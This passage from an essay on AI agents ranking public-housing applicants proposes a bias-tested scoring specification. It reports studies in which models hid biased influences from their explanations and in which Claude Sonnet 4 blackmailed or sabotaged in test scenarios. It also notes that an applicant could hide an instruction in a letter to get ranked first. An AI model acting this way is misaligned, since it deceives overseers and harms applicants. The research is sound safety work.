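In a paired-profile test, changing the surname may still leave an applicant's religion identifiable if the file includes a letter that mentions her mosque. A name can also suggest both social class and ethnicity. As in Rotterdam, changing one trait can't show how a whole group fares in practice, so the office also has to compare real results by group. New York City's Local Law 144, cited in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), already requires audits that compare how often automated hiring tools select each group.

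### Stated reasons and actual influences

A forbidden feature may influence the result even when the agent doesn't mention it in its explanation. Asking for an explanation still helps, because the office can correct the result if the agent does mention such a feature, and it seems easier than running thousands of paired tests.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave two early models ambiguous stories about two people of different backgrounds, with weak evidence against one of them. When the researchers moved the evidence to the other person, the models often still blamed the same person. Their explanations cited the evidence when it supported that choice, dismissed it when it didn't, and almost never mentioned the stereotype.

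Models that write out their reasoning before answering have done somewhat better. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may disclose more, but an office would have to test that.

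Karvonen and Marks found the same problem in hiring. Models inferred candidates' race from details such as the college they had attended, and the models' written reasoning showed no sign of the resulting bias. A rule against inference is therefore hard to enforce by reading explanations. The St Louis study used a more reliable method, analysing which answers had moved households up or down the ranking instead of asking the models. However, that analysis needs a ranking of hundreds of households and can't explain an individual applicant's position.

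### What the developers' rules leave to the council

The companies that make the models publish rules that limit what customers can ask of them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes operators, who build services with Claude, from users, who talk to it. Anthropic wants Claude to treat an operator's instructions roughly as an employee treats a manager's, and to follow unusual ones if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should by default never help with clearly illegal actions against users, including "illegal discrimination based on protected characteristics".

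In a housing office, the user is the officer who asks for the ranking. The applicants are third parties, so that rule doesn't obviously cover them, but more general rules do. Claude shouldn't follow instructions that would involve serious illegality or significant harm to others, and it should consider the wellbeing of people it isn't working for. These rules ought to stop a council from excluding an ethnic group, but probably not from giving points for tidy homes, which is lawful in many places though close to what the Seattle committee did.

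OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's own fundamental rules come first, and developers (the equivalent of Anthropic's operators) have wide freedom within them. OpenAI says it won't allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion", though it doesn't define the phrase there. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a separate section, "Uphold fairness". In the early 2025 edition, this section told models to reject discrimination based on protected traits but let developers set their own lawful definition of fairness. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) keeps the division between fixed rules and defaults that developers can change. OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* in August 2026, and the summary in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions no change on fairness.

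Both companies also tell their models to treat text in documents as information, not as commands. This matters when applicants compete for flats, because one could hide an instruction in a letter telling the agent to rank her first.

Neither set of rules determines whether waiting time should count or how much weight a local connection should get. The developers leave those choices to the council, much as the law leaves most of the weights in the kidney ranking to OPTN.

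### Training on cases and training on reasons

A council, or a company selling to councils, could try to teach an agent by giving it thousands of past housing decisions. An experiment at Anthropic suggests that the data should include the reasons for each decision. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied a different kind of misconduct, using test scenarios in which Claude Sonnet 4 could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to reach a goal. The model did so in 22% of the scenarios.

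The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI behaved properly. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then trained it on responses in which the AI also reasoned about its values and obligations, and the rate fell to about 3%.

A third set of training material did as well with much less text. In it, a person asked for advice on an ethical problem, and the AI gave a thoughtful answer. These conversations were quite unlike the tests because the AI faced no temptation of its own. The model trained on them also did better than the others in a broader assessment of behaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate was 19%.

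Examples without reasons can be ambiguous, as choices about heavy drinkers were in the kidney surveys, and this may be part of the explanation. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended values they had been trained on beforehand. A model that learns only that a council ranked one family above another has to infer the reason, and may then rank the next family wrongly.

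The experiments don't cover allocation, and blackmail is a much clearer wrong than giving too much weight to a local connection. They also concern training, whereas most councils would only write instructions for a finished model. Giving the reason for each rule in those instructions takes little effort and will help the officers who read them, but it may not bring the same improvement as the training did.

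### A specification for an agent that ranks housing applicants

The specification below is an inference from the cases in earlier sections and the studies above, and nobody has tested it. It assumes a council that lets flats to people on a waiting list and wants an agent to read the applications.

For each applicant, the agent fills in a table of permitted facts and proposes points for each fact, quoting the sentence in the file that supports it. A simple formula then adds the points, so the agent doesn't rank anyone directly. The letter about the church isn't an input to the formula, so the council regains some of the control that a fixed table gives.

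| Part | Instruction | Case behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Offer each flat to the household that most needs to leave its present home, not to the one likely to be the best tenant. | Austria favoured people with middling prospects, while US homelessness services favour the neediest. |
| Eligibility | Exclude a household only if the law does, the flat is too small for it or someone in it couldn't use the flat. | Boston stopped some children from applying to popular schools when it made distance an eligibility rule. |
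| Points for need | Give up to 80 for danger, homelessness, overcrowding and illness that the home makes worse, on a published scale. | OPTN ties each feature in the kidney ranking to a permitted purpose. |
| Points for waiting | Give one for each year since the need began, up to ten, even if the household applied later. | Kidney patients get credit for dialysis before they register. |
| Points for local ties | Give five for living or working in the district. | At the day centre, a large bonus for residence put Ben ahead of someone in greater need. |
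| Forbidden features | Ignore ethnicity, nationality, religion, sex, occupation, relatives' conduct and anyone's impression of the applicant's character. Where the law requires lawful residence, check the permit. | Dutch officials used nationality when they could have looked up residence status, and Rotterdam scored caseworkers' impressions. |
| Forbidden inferences | Don't guess a forbidden feature from a name, address, school or language. Don't read anything into a blank answer. | Yale used "geographical diversity" to admit fewer Jewish students. |
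| Sources | Read only the application file. Don't search the web or other agencies' records. | The Dutch SyRI law let officials combine 17 categories of data. |
| Bias tests | Staff keep ethnicity, sex and nationality in a separate file that the agent can't open, and compare results by group. | Amsterdam found its model's bias with data that it had kept out of the model. |
| Tie-break | Ordinary software draws a random number. The agent takes no part. | Chile's formula for replacing random numbers could have favoured people by when they were born or arrived. |
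| Referral | Pass the file to an officer if a fact seems to affect need but isn't on the list, or if two readings of the file differ by more than five points. | Allegheny County's family score left out the allegation that had prompted the call. |
| Amendment | Only councillors may change the list, in public, after seeing whose places would change. Applicants' representatives may propose changes, including an end to the agent's use. | Boston's walk-zone priority had almost no effect for years, and Amsterdam went ahead despite its claimants' council. |

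The example of an invented applicant, Sofia, shows how the instructions would work. She writes that mould in her flat gives her son asthma attacks, she works as a nurse, she sings in a church choir, and she moved to the district from Eritrea two years ago. Near the end she adds, "He has found out where we live."

The agent proposes 42 points for Sofia: 25 for the asthma, 10 for an overcrowded bedroom, 5 for living in the district and 2 for two years of need. It leaves out the choir, the job and Eritrea. Sofia hasn't ticked the box for danger at home, but her last sentence suggests that she is in danger, so the agent asks an officer to call her the same day. If the officer confirms it and the scale gives 30 points for danger, her total rises to 72.

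Under a ban on all inference, the agent would have had to ignore that sentence, and noticing such sentences is the best reason to use an agent. The specification therefore lets the agent infer a permitted feature, but an officer must confirm the feature before it earns points.

A forbidden feature could still influence how many points the agent gives for asthma. The council can test for this by removing the choir from Sofia's letter, changing her surname and country of origin, and having the agent read the file again. The points for asthma should stay the same, apart from random variation. This test is easier to interpret than one on an overall ranking, which combines many considerations. The council can test a permitted feature the same way. If removing the mould from the letter doesn't lower the score, the agent isn't using a fact that it should.

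Separate software should draw the random number, partly because models rarely chose the coin flip in the kidney study. An agent that can always find a slight reason to prefer one family would never declare a tie, so the lottery would never be used. Setting points in advance on a published scale also lets the council see how often ties will occur, and therefore how much the lottery will matter.

### What a list misses and what discretion lets in

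Any fixed list will leave out facts that matter. A man might need a particular flat because he looks after a neighbour with dementia, and the table has no entry for that. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules because rules "often fail to anticipate every situation". A capable agent that understood the purpose might see that the neighbour's illness is relevant to where the man should live, though perhaps not to how badly he needs to leave his present home.

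But Askell and colleagues also say that clear rules make most sense in certain cases, including when mistakes are serious enough that people must be able to predict and check decisions. Public housing is such a case. An applicant who loses a flat because of an unlisted consideration can't prepare for it or challenge it, and the agent may not apply the same consideration when it would help the next applicant.

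Discretion can also let in grounds that the official rules leave out, as when a member of the Seattle committee presented churchgoing as "moral strength". A language model can write a plausible link between almost any fact and a family's need, and it can do so for every file in the office. If the instructions only told the agent to use its judgment, an officer reading its explanations would be unlikely to notice that nurses or churchgoers kept ranking slightly higher.

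Referral is a compromise between the list and open discretion. If the agent refers 5% of files to officers, the list still governs most decisions, but at 40% much of the allocation depends on the officers' judgment and whatever prejudices they bring. Applicants whose lives don't fit the form will depend on them most. The council should therefore publish how many files the agent refers and compare the results by group. Officers should describe in words what changed their decision instead of choosing a code. When the same fact keeps coming up, as care for a neighbour might, the councillors can decide in public whether to add it to the list and how many points it should earn.
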